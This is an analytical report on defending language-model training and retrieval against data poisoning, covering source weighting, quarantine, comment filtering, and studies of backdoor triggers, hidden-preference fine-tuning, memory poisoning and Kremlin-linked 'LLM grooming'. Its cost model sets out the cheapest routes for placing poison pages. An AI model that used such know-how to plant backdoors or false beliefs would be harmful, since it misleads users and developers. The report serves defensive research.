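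Wikipedia's snapshots have changed since then, though apparently for other reasons. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, ended the mid-month snapshots in January 2026, according to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It also began to publish a new set of files, which it builds from a stored table of page revisions, according to its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025). Its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now directs users of the old XML files to the new ones.

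An attacker therefore has one chance a month instead of two, and the timings measured in 2022 may not apply to the new files. But the old system still produces a file of current articles, which many text-processing tools use, and the foundation's notes on the change mention neither random order nor a delay for corrections.

Developers can add these defences themselves without waiting for the foundation. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, lets customers choose when to refresh a snapshot and offers a live stream of changes. A developer could take a snapshot on an unannounced date, wait a few days, and then apply the corrections made since. This would discard very little good-faith text, because most good edits are still in place after a few days.

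### Separating comments from the main text

The most direct fix for ordinary pages is to treat comments separately. Graf and colleagues suggest that text extractors could remove comments or put them through stricter filters. In their appendix, 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, so an extractor that recognised WordPress's usual page layout would handle most of these pages. If an extractor found 90% of comments, an attacker would have to post ten times as many to get the same number through.

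On a blog, this would discard mostly small talk, along with some useful corrections, such as a reader's warning that the slug pellets in an article are dangerous to hedgehogs. On the gardening forum, it would discard nearly everything, because users wrote the whole thread. Question-and-answer sites and wikis have the same problem. Separating comments also doesn't help with guest articles or hacked pages, where the outsider's text is in the main part of the page.

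### Down-weighting pages that anyone can post on

A developer could instead give less weight to any page that accepts comments without an account, as Graf and colleagues also suggest. If 23% of pages with comments accept them this way, such pages make up about 0.8% of all crawled pages, so even removing them all would shrink a large corpus only slightly.

But the loss would fall mainly on small sites. A retired gardener's careful 2,000-word article would lose weight because of the comment form beneath it, even if nobody had ever used it. The remaining 77% of pages with comments would keep their full weight, although an attacker can get past an account requirement by registering. The crawler also records only whether a page accepts comments now, so it would miss pages whose owners closed the form after a hostile comment arrived.

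Site owners could reduce the risk at its source by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and reviewing comments. Changing WordPress's default settings would affect many sites at once, but the developer of a language model can't make that change.

### Comparing snapshots over time

A developer can compare two captures of the same page to see which passages are new. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages where new comments have appeared between crawls. Comparing captures could also help identify hacked sites, for example if a ten-year-old article about slugs gained a paragraph about investments.

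The method needs an earlier capture, though, and many pages have none. It misses a hostile comment that was already on the page at the first capture, and it flags every active discussion.

A less strict rule would accept a new passage only if it was still there at a later capture. This would give moderators on a well-run forum time to remove the worst posts, but a hostile comment on an abandoned blog would pass because no one would take it down. The developer would also lose recent text from every site, including the first discussions of a new pest or a software bug, and every page that the crawler visited only once.

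### Scoring accounts or passages

Scoring accounts comes closer to judging the writer. The developer could give more weight to Peter Moss's reply because he has posted for ten years and other members rarely report his posts. This suits wikis well, because their edit history shows which account added each sentence and how long that account's earlier edits lasted. On forums, the extractor would have to keep the user name beside each reply, which most current pipelines don't do.

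This would discard text by anonymous contributors and a lot of text by newcomers, including people who register just to answer the one question they know about. An attacker could prepare accounts in advance, buy old ones, or steal Moss's. The scores also don't transfer between sites, so someone with a long record on one forum would start with no record on another.

A developer could score each passage by its content without knowing who wrote it, then delete one bad reply and keep the rest of the thread. But hostile text makes up an even smaller share of passages than of pages. Suppose a crawl has a million pages with 20 passages each, and 250 of the 20 million passages are hostile. A test that catches 90% of the hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 200,000 innocent ones. Someone checking the flagged passages by hand would read nearly 900 for each hostile one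 they found, compared with about 45 pages if the same test judged whole pages. Automatic deletion would remove only 1% of the innocent text, but it would leave some answers without their questions.

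## Methods of weighting training data by source, and their tests

Source weighting means including, excluding or sampling training documents according to how much the developer trusts their source. The developer could measure that trust with any of the signals described so far, such as a domain's age, a signature or a link score. The table shows four ways to use these signals.

| Method | Inputs | What the developer does | Output |
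|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist or allowlist | A list of bad or good sources | Removes the listed sources, or keeps only those | A smaller corpus |
| Trust-weighted sampling | A trust score for each source | Draws documents from high-scoring sources more often | A corpus with a different mix |
| Source labels | Each document's address | Puts the address before the text during training | The same documents, with a label the model can learn from |
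| Quarantine | The date each source first appeared, and some way to check it | Holds new or unknown sources back until they pass the check | Accepted, rejected and waiting documents |

There appears to be no published test of any of these methods against poisoned data in large language model pretraining. Existing tests cover fine-tuning, document retrieval after training, or pretraining without an attacker.

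### Lists and quarantine

A blocklist admits any source it doesn't name, so a poisoner can use a new domain until someone reports it. An allowlist prevents this by excluding every source it doesn't name, but that also shuts out legitimate ones, such as a retired gardener's site.

A small share of hosts supplies most of a web corpus. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest 0.2% of hosts in DCLM, by document count, supplied 41.6% of the data, and the largest 2% supplied 65.1%. Reviewers building an allowlist could therefore cover a lot of text quickly by starting with the largest hosts. But some large hosts, such as Wikipedia, consist of text contributed by the public, and about a third of the corpus comes from the other 98% of hosts, which have roughly 100 documents or fewer each.

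Quarantine lets a developer postpone the decision to accept or reject a new domain. When the crawler finds one, the developer stores its pages but doesn't train on them. The developer then needs a rule for ending the quarantine, because time alone does little if nobody reviews the pages. A person could read a sample, or the developer could wait until already accepted sources link to the site. If the check never happens, quarantine has the same effect as an allowlist but adds storage costs.

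### Sampling in proportion to trust

A softer method keeps every source but changes how often the model sees it. Suppose source s has a trust score t_s between 0 and 1, the pool contains n_j documents from each source j, and the developer wants a training set of M documents. The expected number of copies of each document from source s is

c_s = M × t_s^k / Σ n_j × t_j^k,

where the sum runs over all sources. The exponent k sets how much the score matters. At k = 0 it has no effect, and at k = 1 the copies are proportional to trust. A very large k leaves only the highest-scoring sources, which amounts to an allowlist.

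This example uses invented scores for a pool of a million documents in three groups, and a training set of the same size. At k = 1, the scores sum to 300,000 × 0.9 + 600,000 × 0.3 + 100,000 × 0.1 = 460,000. Each document from an established source therefore appears an average of 1,000,000 × 0.9 ÷ 460,000 ≈ 1.96 times.

| Group | Documents | Trust score | Copies of each, k = 1 | Copies of each, k = 2 |
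|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established sources | 300,000 | 0.9 | 1.96 | 2.72 |
| Unknown sources | 600,000 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Suspect sources | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

If an attacker has 250 poison documents on an unknown domain, the model trains on about 163 copies at k = 1 and about 75 at k = 2. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, an attack with 250 documents succeeded and one with 100 failed, so k = 2 might stop that attack but k = 1 might not.

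But if the same 250 documents are replies on established forums, the model trains on about 490 copies at k = 1 and 680 at k = 2. Sampling by trust then helps the attacker, because it repeats the poison along with the good text around it. Souly and colleagues used different documents, though, and repeated copies may not have the same effect. A developer could avoid the amplification by capping copies at one per document, so that the score can only reduce a document's weight.

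### What developers do about sources now

Open corpora use web addresses mainly to exclude pages. Among the Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues tested, only the blocklists use a page's address. The others use its text, and the last of them is a small classifier that scores the page's quality. The page passes if its score exceeds a threshold that depends on its topic.

DCLM uses a classifier of the same type. FineWeb relies on blocklists and rules, and its offshoot FineWeb-Edu adds a score for how educational a page seems. These classifiers score only a page's text, so a competent but slanted article about slug pellets gets the same score on a gardening club's site as on a domain registered yesterday.

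The Olmo 3 team sampled some documents more often than others based on text quality. A developer could use the same method with a trust score in place of the quality score, or multiply the two scores.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) omits how the company built its dataset. Anthropic's system cards mention public web text, third-party data, and cleaning by deduplication and classification, but not how much weight each source gets. The European Commission's template for the training-data summaries required by the AI Act asks large providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped by amount of content, which shows where text came from but not whether anyone checked the source. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies weight sources by trust, though they may well do so.

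### What security agencies advise

In May 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It is aimed mainly at organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government departments and defence contractors. The agencies' general advice is to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, record where data came from and what happened to it, and keep that record in a signed log that people can add to but not alter. They also advise that anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision.

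For web crawls, the same document calls ad hoc choices about which domains to trust an "insufficient" way of following this advice, and says developers should look for consensus instead. This is Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting only what appears on many different sites, which would exclude most original writing. The document tells organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

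The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues published results that cast doubt on this. Extra clean text didn't protect their larger models, though further clean training slowly weakened one backdoor.

The NSA and its partners admit that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious text at web scale. They want developers of large models to attest to their filtering methods and provide test results, but few such results exist for source weighting.

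### Two early defences

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo et al., 2017) used provenance to defend classifiers against poisoned training data. The method grouped training examples by origin, such as the device that recorded them. It compared a classifier trained with a group to one trained without it, and discarded groups that made the classifier worse. One version needed some data that the defender already trusted, but another did not. The paper reported that the method detected more poison than earlier methods that ignored origins.

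Retraining a model to test each source is feasible for a system with a few dozen sensors, but not for a language model trained on text from 35 million domains. A developer could instead test large groups of domains on small models. But a backdoor hardly affects ordinary performance, so the model would probably score the same with or without the group that contains the poisoned text. The test works best against an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse.

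*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) extended a system for authenticating photographs and videos so that signed manifests could cover datasets, training software and finished models. A developer can then detect whether anyone has altered a dataset since its publisher signed it. As with content credentials, the signature does not protect against a dataset that was already poisoned when the publisher signed it.

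### Fine-tuning data that looks clean

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuning study, shows why a developer might want source information in addition to filters. A "teacher" model wrote short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature, under a hidden instruction to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The team deleted every answer that seemed to mention or favour the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest.

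The models picked up the preference anyway. In one test on 20,000 examples, using Qwen3-14B with Reagan as the target, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 0% for a model trained on clean answers. The team tried 11 defences that examine or change the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One defence used a language model as a filter and told it exactly how the attack worked. Another used a model to paraphrase every answer.

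Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model, but they didn't test provenance. In their main experiments every training example was poisoned, so using provenance as a defence would have meant rejecting the supplier. A developer with no reason to distrust the supplier would still have accepted the data.

The attack also depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Halving a bad source's weight should therefore weaken this kind of attack, but when the number of poisoned documents matters, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, cutting them from 1,000 to 500 might achieve nothing.

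### AuthRank and threat reports

Most tests of source trust concern retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and passes the best matches to the model. The model isn't retrained, so an operator who finds a bad document can simply delete it.

AuthRank, which Jia and colleagues first released in October 2025, applies PageRank to reports about hackers and malware. Such reports rarely link to each other, so the system has to infer the links:

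1. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and rates, from 0 to 1, how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one.
2. The software treats each rating as the strength of a link from the later document to the earlier one and computes PageRank.
3. It lowers the scores of old documents, by one percentage point for each month past a set age. It also adds credit for the average score of each author's previous work.
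4. When a question arrives, it finds twice as many relevant documents as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

The last step prevents a famous but irrelevant document from pushing out a relevant one. The model also receives the scores and an instruction to prefer high-scoring documents.

Jia and colleagues tested the system on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions, with one to five poisoned documents per question. They report that accuracy improved by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset doesn't include dates or authors, so the test covered only the inferred links.

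They then tried five questions about known hacking groups, using a collection of about 300 excerpts and ten poisoned passages for each question. The system answered four correctly. When asked which country the group Cozy Bear belonged to, for example, it ranked a Wikipedia passage, which scored 0.92, above poisoned ones, which scored at most 0.31. For the fifth question, the search found only poisoned passages, and the model declined to answer. With only five questions, the team is right to describe these cases as illustrations.

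In another case, an attacker published a blog post declaring a domain harmless before using the domain to spread malware. The model repeated the claim without AuthRank, but with AuthRank it replied that it didn't know, because no document about the domain had a high score. An honest researcher's report would get the same low score if it were the first on a new threat, and the team didn't measure how often this happens. Poisoned documents also gained some links by including true statements.

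### 360 false memories

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested source trust on an AI agent's memory, a store of past conversations that the agent searches for facts. He works for the company that makes the system he tested, though several of his results are unfavourable to it.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is hidden in a long chat history. For each question, a language model invented a false answer and wrote it into three short exchanges as fact. One false answer was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300.

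Before saving an entry, the system screens its content for attacks. The screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false entries, which contained no instructions. The sentence "You have 15 playlists" does not by itself show that the number is wrong.

The system's other defence gives each entry a trust value according to how it arrived. The user's own conversations get 0.7, and text from websites or outside tools gets 0. When the agent searches its memory, the software ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question, their trust value and a few other factors. If w_s is the weight on similarity and w_t the weight on trust, an untrusted entry overtakes a trusted one when its advantage in similarity exceeds

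0.7 × w_t / w_s.

The product shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false entries echoed the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, easily enough to overcome that margin. Accuracy with the defence was 0.317 rather than 0.300, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. He tested these weights on three versions of the memory.

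| Which entries were untrusted | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 360 false ones | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| The false ones and many harmless ones | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The true answers, with no attack | 0.858 | 0.042 |

In the first version, only false entries were labeled untrusted, so the label showed which entries were false. In the more realistic second version, about 19% of the memory was harmless text labeled untrusted, so roughly 19 out of 20 untrusted entries were harmless. Accuracy still rose to 0.700. The noisier labels gave a better result because the harmless untrusted entries never contained the answers, so hiding them also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore calls 0.700 an upper bound.

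In the third version, the true answers came from untrusted sources, and the search retrieved none of them for any of the 120 questions. The agent mostly admitted that it didn't know, though. The new weights effectively excluded untrusted text rather than just favoring trusted text, since some trusted entry was always similar enough to rank above the untrusted ones.

He concludes that no single weight works in a sum like this one, because any weight that stops the attacker also hides honest text. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can be untrusted, but hasn't built such a system. The limit would let an honest answer through when no trusted source had one, but it could let a false answer through instead.

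The arithmetic doesn't apply to pretraining, where there is no question to match, but the third version has a close equivalent. If the only good page about a rare slug is on an unknown site, an allowlist of trusted sites removes it, and the model can't learn information that appears only there.

### Problems with the retrieval tests

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, argue that many retrieval defences look better than they are because of how researchers write the poisoned documents used in tests. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, at least eight used poisoned documents that contained the target question word for word, following the code of the well-known PoisonedRAG attack. In five others, the poisoned documents had a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated passage. A filter can catch these documents by spotting the giveaway, which a real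 attacker could leave out.

In one test, deleting the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages, with no other change, raised the share of passages that a filter called RAGuard missed from 19% to 76%. The search still found 93% of the passages for the questions they targeted.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations also don't report how many honest documents the defence would block at its threshold. Without that figure, a perfect detection rate may mean only that the defence blocks nearly everything.

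Kumar and Sahaym built a source-trust score, but in their tests the source's name always revealed whether a document was poisoned, so they say that none of their trust results count as evidence of detection. Karunanidhi's first version had the same flaw, which he fixed in the second. The criticism may also apply to AuthRank, because Jia and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's version of MS MARCO, and AuthRank infers its links from the text. AuthRank's improvement could therefore depend partly on how the poisoned text was worded.

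A fair test would put poisoned and clean text on the same sources. For a web corpus, it would include poisoned replies on good forums and clean pages on new domains.

### Source labels in pretraining

Gao and colleagues studied labels in pretraining with a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model can use this line to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the line itself. For the last 10%, a "cooldown", the documents have no labels, so that the model learns to work without them. The cooldown is essential because a model trained only on labelled text did much worse when tested without labels.

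A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with source labels on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for the same model without labels. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Each figure comes from a single run because of the cost, but labels also helped at three other model sizes and on two other corpora.

The labels also changed how the model behaved, because it had learned something about what to expect from each source. With no worked examples in the prompt, it answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's.

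Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, using the same string for every document from one host, and the average score was again 56.7. The labels evidently only had to show which documents belonged together, and didn't need to include a recognisable name like Wikipedia. Labels describing each document's topic worked almost as well. The earlier result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned which sources to trust. The researchers suggest that it may learn to give priority to useful groups, or may simply organise the training data better without learning which groups are good. Their results don't settle which explanation is right.

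Other pretraining studies also found that labelling documents can speed up learning. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model's predictions improved faster when each document began with its full URL. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up learning but coarse ones did not. A plain "trusted" or "unknown" tag is about as coarse as a label can be, so it may do little for ordinary performance. Neither study tested whether such a tag would make a model harder to poison.

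Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, studied useful and useless sources more directly by training models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text, then testing how many biographical facts the models remembered. Adding a special token at the start of each biography improved recall. They argued that the token helps a model recognise a source rich in knowledge, much as a web address might. Gao and colleagues caution that the experiment had only two synthetic sources and no real addresses. A source rich in knowledge may also be dishonest, and the experiment did not test this because none of the text was written to deceive.

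### Whether models learn whom to believe

The most direct evidence that models can learn to trust a source comes from fine-tuning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about what made-up names stood for, and on questions and answers that used the names. They marked the statements that agreed with the answers with one random tag and the rest with another.

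In a second round, the models trained on statements about new names, some with each tag, but without answers. They learned more from statements with the reliable tag, even though nothing in the new statements showed which were true. The models had learned from earlier training which tag was reliable, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

This is encouraging for source weighting because nobody had to tell the models which tag was reliable. If the effect also occurs with web addresses, a model might learn less from a site that had often been wrong. But the experiment had clear tags and plenty of evidence about each. A new domain has no record for the model to learn from, and on a forum, the good replies would also lead the model to learn more from a hostile one.

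### A trigger that no trusted source contradicts

A learned preference for reliable sources works best when sources disagree. For example, a poisoned page might claim that slug pellets are safe for hedgehogs while hundreds of reliable pages contradict it. A model that has learned which sources are reliable can use that preference to favor the true claim, and even a model trained without source labels is exposed to the true claim far more often.

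A preference for trusted sources can help when sources disagree, but a backdoor trigger need not create any disagreement. In Souly and colleagues' attack, gibberish followed a rare keyword that no gardening site or encyclopedia uses. The model can learn to produce gibberish after that keyword without making its predictions worse on any trusted page.

Labels could still help in two ways. The model might learn less from any document with a distrusted label, as the tag experiment suggests. Or it might learn to produce gibberish after the keyword only when the label gives the attacker's address. But it might also learn to do so with any address or none. The training data favours neither outcome, because the keyword appears there only with the attacker's address.

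Even if the model confined the rule, the protection would be incomplete. If 250 poison documents were spread evenly through MeCo's training, about 25 would fall in the cooldown and carry no label. That is far fewer than the 100 documents with which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' tests, but the model would already have seen the other 225. Someone who can put the keyword into a model's prompt can also often put a web address there.

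Excluding a source doesn't depend on any of this, because a model can't learn from documents it isn't trained on. Lists, quarantine and sampling are therefore more likely to work against triggers than labels are, provided the developer can tell which sources to exclude.

A small experiment could test whether source labels confine a backdoor to its source. Souly and colleagues leave defences to future work, but their smallest model had 600 million parameters and needed only about 12 billion training tokens. A team could train that model with and without labels, putting the 250 poisoned documents first on one new domain, then on 250 respectable forums. They could then test the keyword with the attacker's address, a trusted address and no address.

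## What source weighting costs the attacker and the corpus

A developer who gives unknown sites less weight makes attacks through them more expensive. But an attacker can switch to another kind of site, and honest pages on unknown sites also lose weight. A simple cost model shows when lowering a weight still hurts the attacker and when it only hurts honest publishers.

### The cheapest route sets the price

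Suppose an attacker wants a model to train on poison documents k times in total, counting repeats. There are several routes, such as registering a new domain or posting on someone else's forum. Each route i has three numbers:

- c_i, the cost of placing one page
- p_i, the inclusion probability, or the chance that the page reaches the corpus
- w_i, the sampling weight, or the average number of times the model trains on a page from this route once it is in the corpus.

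One page yields p_i × w_i exposures on average, so each exposure costs c_i/(p_i × w_i). An attacker can mix routes, but no exposure will cost less than the lowest of these ratios. The total is therefore at least

k × min c_i/(p_i × w_i),

and the attacker can pay exactly that by putting every page on the cheapest route. If every weight is 1 and the attacker counts pages instead of dollars, this reduces to the n/p that Graf and colleagues use.

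### Three routes with prices

The table shows this calculation for 250 exposures, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. All the prices are assumptions, as are the inclusion probabilities for new and aged domains. Writing a page costs one cent, posting a comment costs 10 cents, a new domain costs $15, and an aged one costs $200. Each domain holds 1,000 pages, the limit Common Crawl set for unknown domains in 2022. The inclusion probability for comments is the measured 4% for pages with a comment section. Using that figure assumes that moderators leave the comment up and the crawler comes back.

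| Route | Cost per page | Inclusion probability | Pages needed | Total cost at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain | $0.025 | 0.02 | 12,500 | $313 |
| Comment on a trusted site | $0.10 | 0.04 | 6,250 | $625 |
| Bought aged domain | $0.21 | 0.05 | 5,000 | $1,050 |

Which route is cheapest depends on guesses. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought lapsed domains hosting about 40,000 images, so some aged names may cost little more than new ones. At $15 per name, the aged domains would cost $125 in total and be the cheapest route. Lowering the weight of new domains would then not affect the attacker.

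### When a lower weight stops helping

With the table's prices, the attacker starts with new domains. If the developer lowers their weight, the attacker's cost rises until comments become cheaper.

| Weight of new domains | Cost through new domains | What the attacker pays | Honest text lost from new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $313 | $313 | None |
| 0.5 | $625 | $625 | 50% |
| 0.1 | $3,125 | $625 | 90% |
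| 0 (exclusion) | Route closed | $625 | 100% |

A weight of 0.1 raises the number of pages needed tenfold, from 12,500 to 125,000, but an attacker with enough money could still place them. Exclusion blocks the route however much the attacker spends, if the developer recognises every new domain. In this example, though, the attacker pays $625 whether the developer applies a weight of 0.1 or excludes the source. Lowering the weight below 0.5 discards more honest text without making the attack more expensive.

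The turning point is the down-weighted route's cost per exposure before weighting, divided by the cost per exposure on the next cheapest route. Here it is $1.25 ÷ $2.50, or 0.5. To raise the attacker's cost further, the developer has to make the other routes more expensive too. If an extractor also removed 90% of comments, the comment route would cost $6,250, and the attacker would buy aged domains for $1,050 instead.

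Raising the weight of trusted sites helps an attacker who posts on them, as in the earlier sampling example. The stronger setting in that example, a weight of 2.72, would cut the cost of the comments to $230, less than the original $313, unless the developer capped copies at one per document.

### If k is not constant

In the cost model, k is fixed, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest for simple backdoors. If an attack instead needs a fixed share of the corpus, k grows with the corpus. For the 13-billion-parameter model in that study, a 0.1% share would be about 155,000 documents, and new domains would cost about $194,000 instead of $313. The turning point would still be 0.5, because k multiplies the cost of every route equally. But the attacker would need to register 7,750 new domains, which is much harder to hide.

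The turning point moves if k differs between routes. Comments are short, so an attacker who needs a certain amount of poison text, rather than a certain number of documents, would have to get about 8,400 comments into the corpus, at a cost of $21,000. Aged domains would then be the next cheapest route after new ones, and lowering the weight of new domains would keep raising the attacker's cost until that weight reached about 0.3.

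If a behaviour takes more examples to teach, k rises for every route. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents produced only a trace of the intended behaviour, and placing even that many through new domains would cost $3,130. A company or a government could easily afford that, so at these prices weighting would mostly discourage people with very little money.

### What the model leaves out

An attacker who plans for an average of 250 exposures has only about an even chance of getting at least 250. If each page entered the corpus independently, planning for an average of 277 would raise that chance to about 95%. But pages on one domain tend to be crawled or ignored together, so to be safe, the attacker has to spread them across domains or place many more.

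Defenders can also remove all of a domain's pages at once. The 12,500 pages in the example sit on 13 domains, so an investigator who finds one bad page can discard up to 999 others on the same domain, and perhaps the other 12 domains if their registration records match. Comments on thousands of unrelated sites take much longer to clean up. The formula therefore understates the cost of using domains, by an amount that depends on the chance of detection.

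Legal risk is another missing cost. It probably matters more to a local business than to a government working from abroad.

Finally, the weights change over time. A developer who discovers an attack through comments will filter comments, and attackers will move to other sources. Neither side knows the other's numbers, and an attacker may not find out for a year whether any page reached a model. Poisoned pages also remain in old crawls, so a page captured in a 2025 snapshot can still affect anyone who later trains on that snapshot with weaker filters.

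### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is an example of c being close to zero. This group of pro-Kremlin websites mostly republishes and translates material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it started in April 2022 and had grown to about 150 domains in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that it publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. At that rate, even with a weight of 0.1, the network would have as much influence as 360,000 fully weighted articles a year.

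Few people read the sites. NewsGuard reports that one of the English-language ones had 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for crawlers, partly because the sites were so hard for people to use, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The sites could also be badly made, but either way they are a good example of cheaply made pages from sources with a poor reputation, as NewsGuard rates the network 7.5 out of 100.

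NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a prompt that tried to get the chatbot to write misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% gave no real answer. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise when asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

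*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different conclusion. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, including four that used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The two studies differ more on false claims than on citations. Pravda links appeared in 12% of NewsGuard's answers and 8% of Alyukov's, but 34% of NewsGuard's answers repeated a false claim, compared with 5% of Alyukov's. NewsGuard asked more leading questions and counted an answer as misinformation even if the answer repeated the claim with a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts.

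They think that most of the citations come from data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. Their evidence is the way citations varied with the question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

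If flooding the web had changed the chatbots' answers about the war in general, their answers about the well-known claims would probably have changed too. But the study was small, used only English, and can't rule out that someone fills data voids on purpose. The study argues that this is unlikely because the network copies everything, whether or not other media cover the topic. That argument only addresses intent, since a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them.

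Citations may not explain the false answers either. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations to Pravda. Gemini's errors could have come from its training data, other websites or invention, and we can't tell which from the study.

### Later tests of chatbots

Later results vary just as widely, mostly because the testers chose different questions.

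- In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from another Russian outlet, one that is under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian summary of Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), reports that 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread the propaganda, while 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI objected that the model tested was out of use and had never been part of ChatGPT.
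- A month later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described how chatbots and search engines handled 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Its verdict was "surprisingly well".
- The German broadcaster NDR counted over 800,000 articles on the network's German site, but the chatbots it tested named Pravda as a source for only two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.
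- In October 2026, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each. The study had deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

The last result fits Alyukov and colleagues' account of where chatbots fail, but it also shows that they often fail when a question reaches a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target such gaps, and an article on Lawfare treats some of the failures as accidental and others as deliberate. The two explanations are compatible, since a gap in coverage makes a chatbot vulnerable and a propaganda network supplies the text that fills it.

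Estimates of how many people see such answers are mostly guesswork. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine per month in the EU. It multiplies survey data on chatbot use by search trends and several other rough figures, so their errors compound.

### Live search and training

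Most of these tests measure what chatbots find when they search the web, which has little to do with how a developer weights training data. If a chatbot cites a Pravda page, the chatbot's operator can block the domain the same day, but removing something a model learned in training is much harder.

The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). It found about 40,000 pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It then looked for memorised propaganda in Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B by giving the model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest.

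The test couldn't measure the Pravda network's influence, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. The results for other propaganda were mixed:

- The model reproduced a January 2023 article about Ukrainian "biolabs" from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
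- Several sites in a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run. The archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text.

DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence, because Common Crawl is raw material and developers discard most of it before training. The Doppelgänger result suggests that Meta's filters may have removed those pages, although a model can learn from a page without memorising it.

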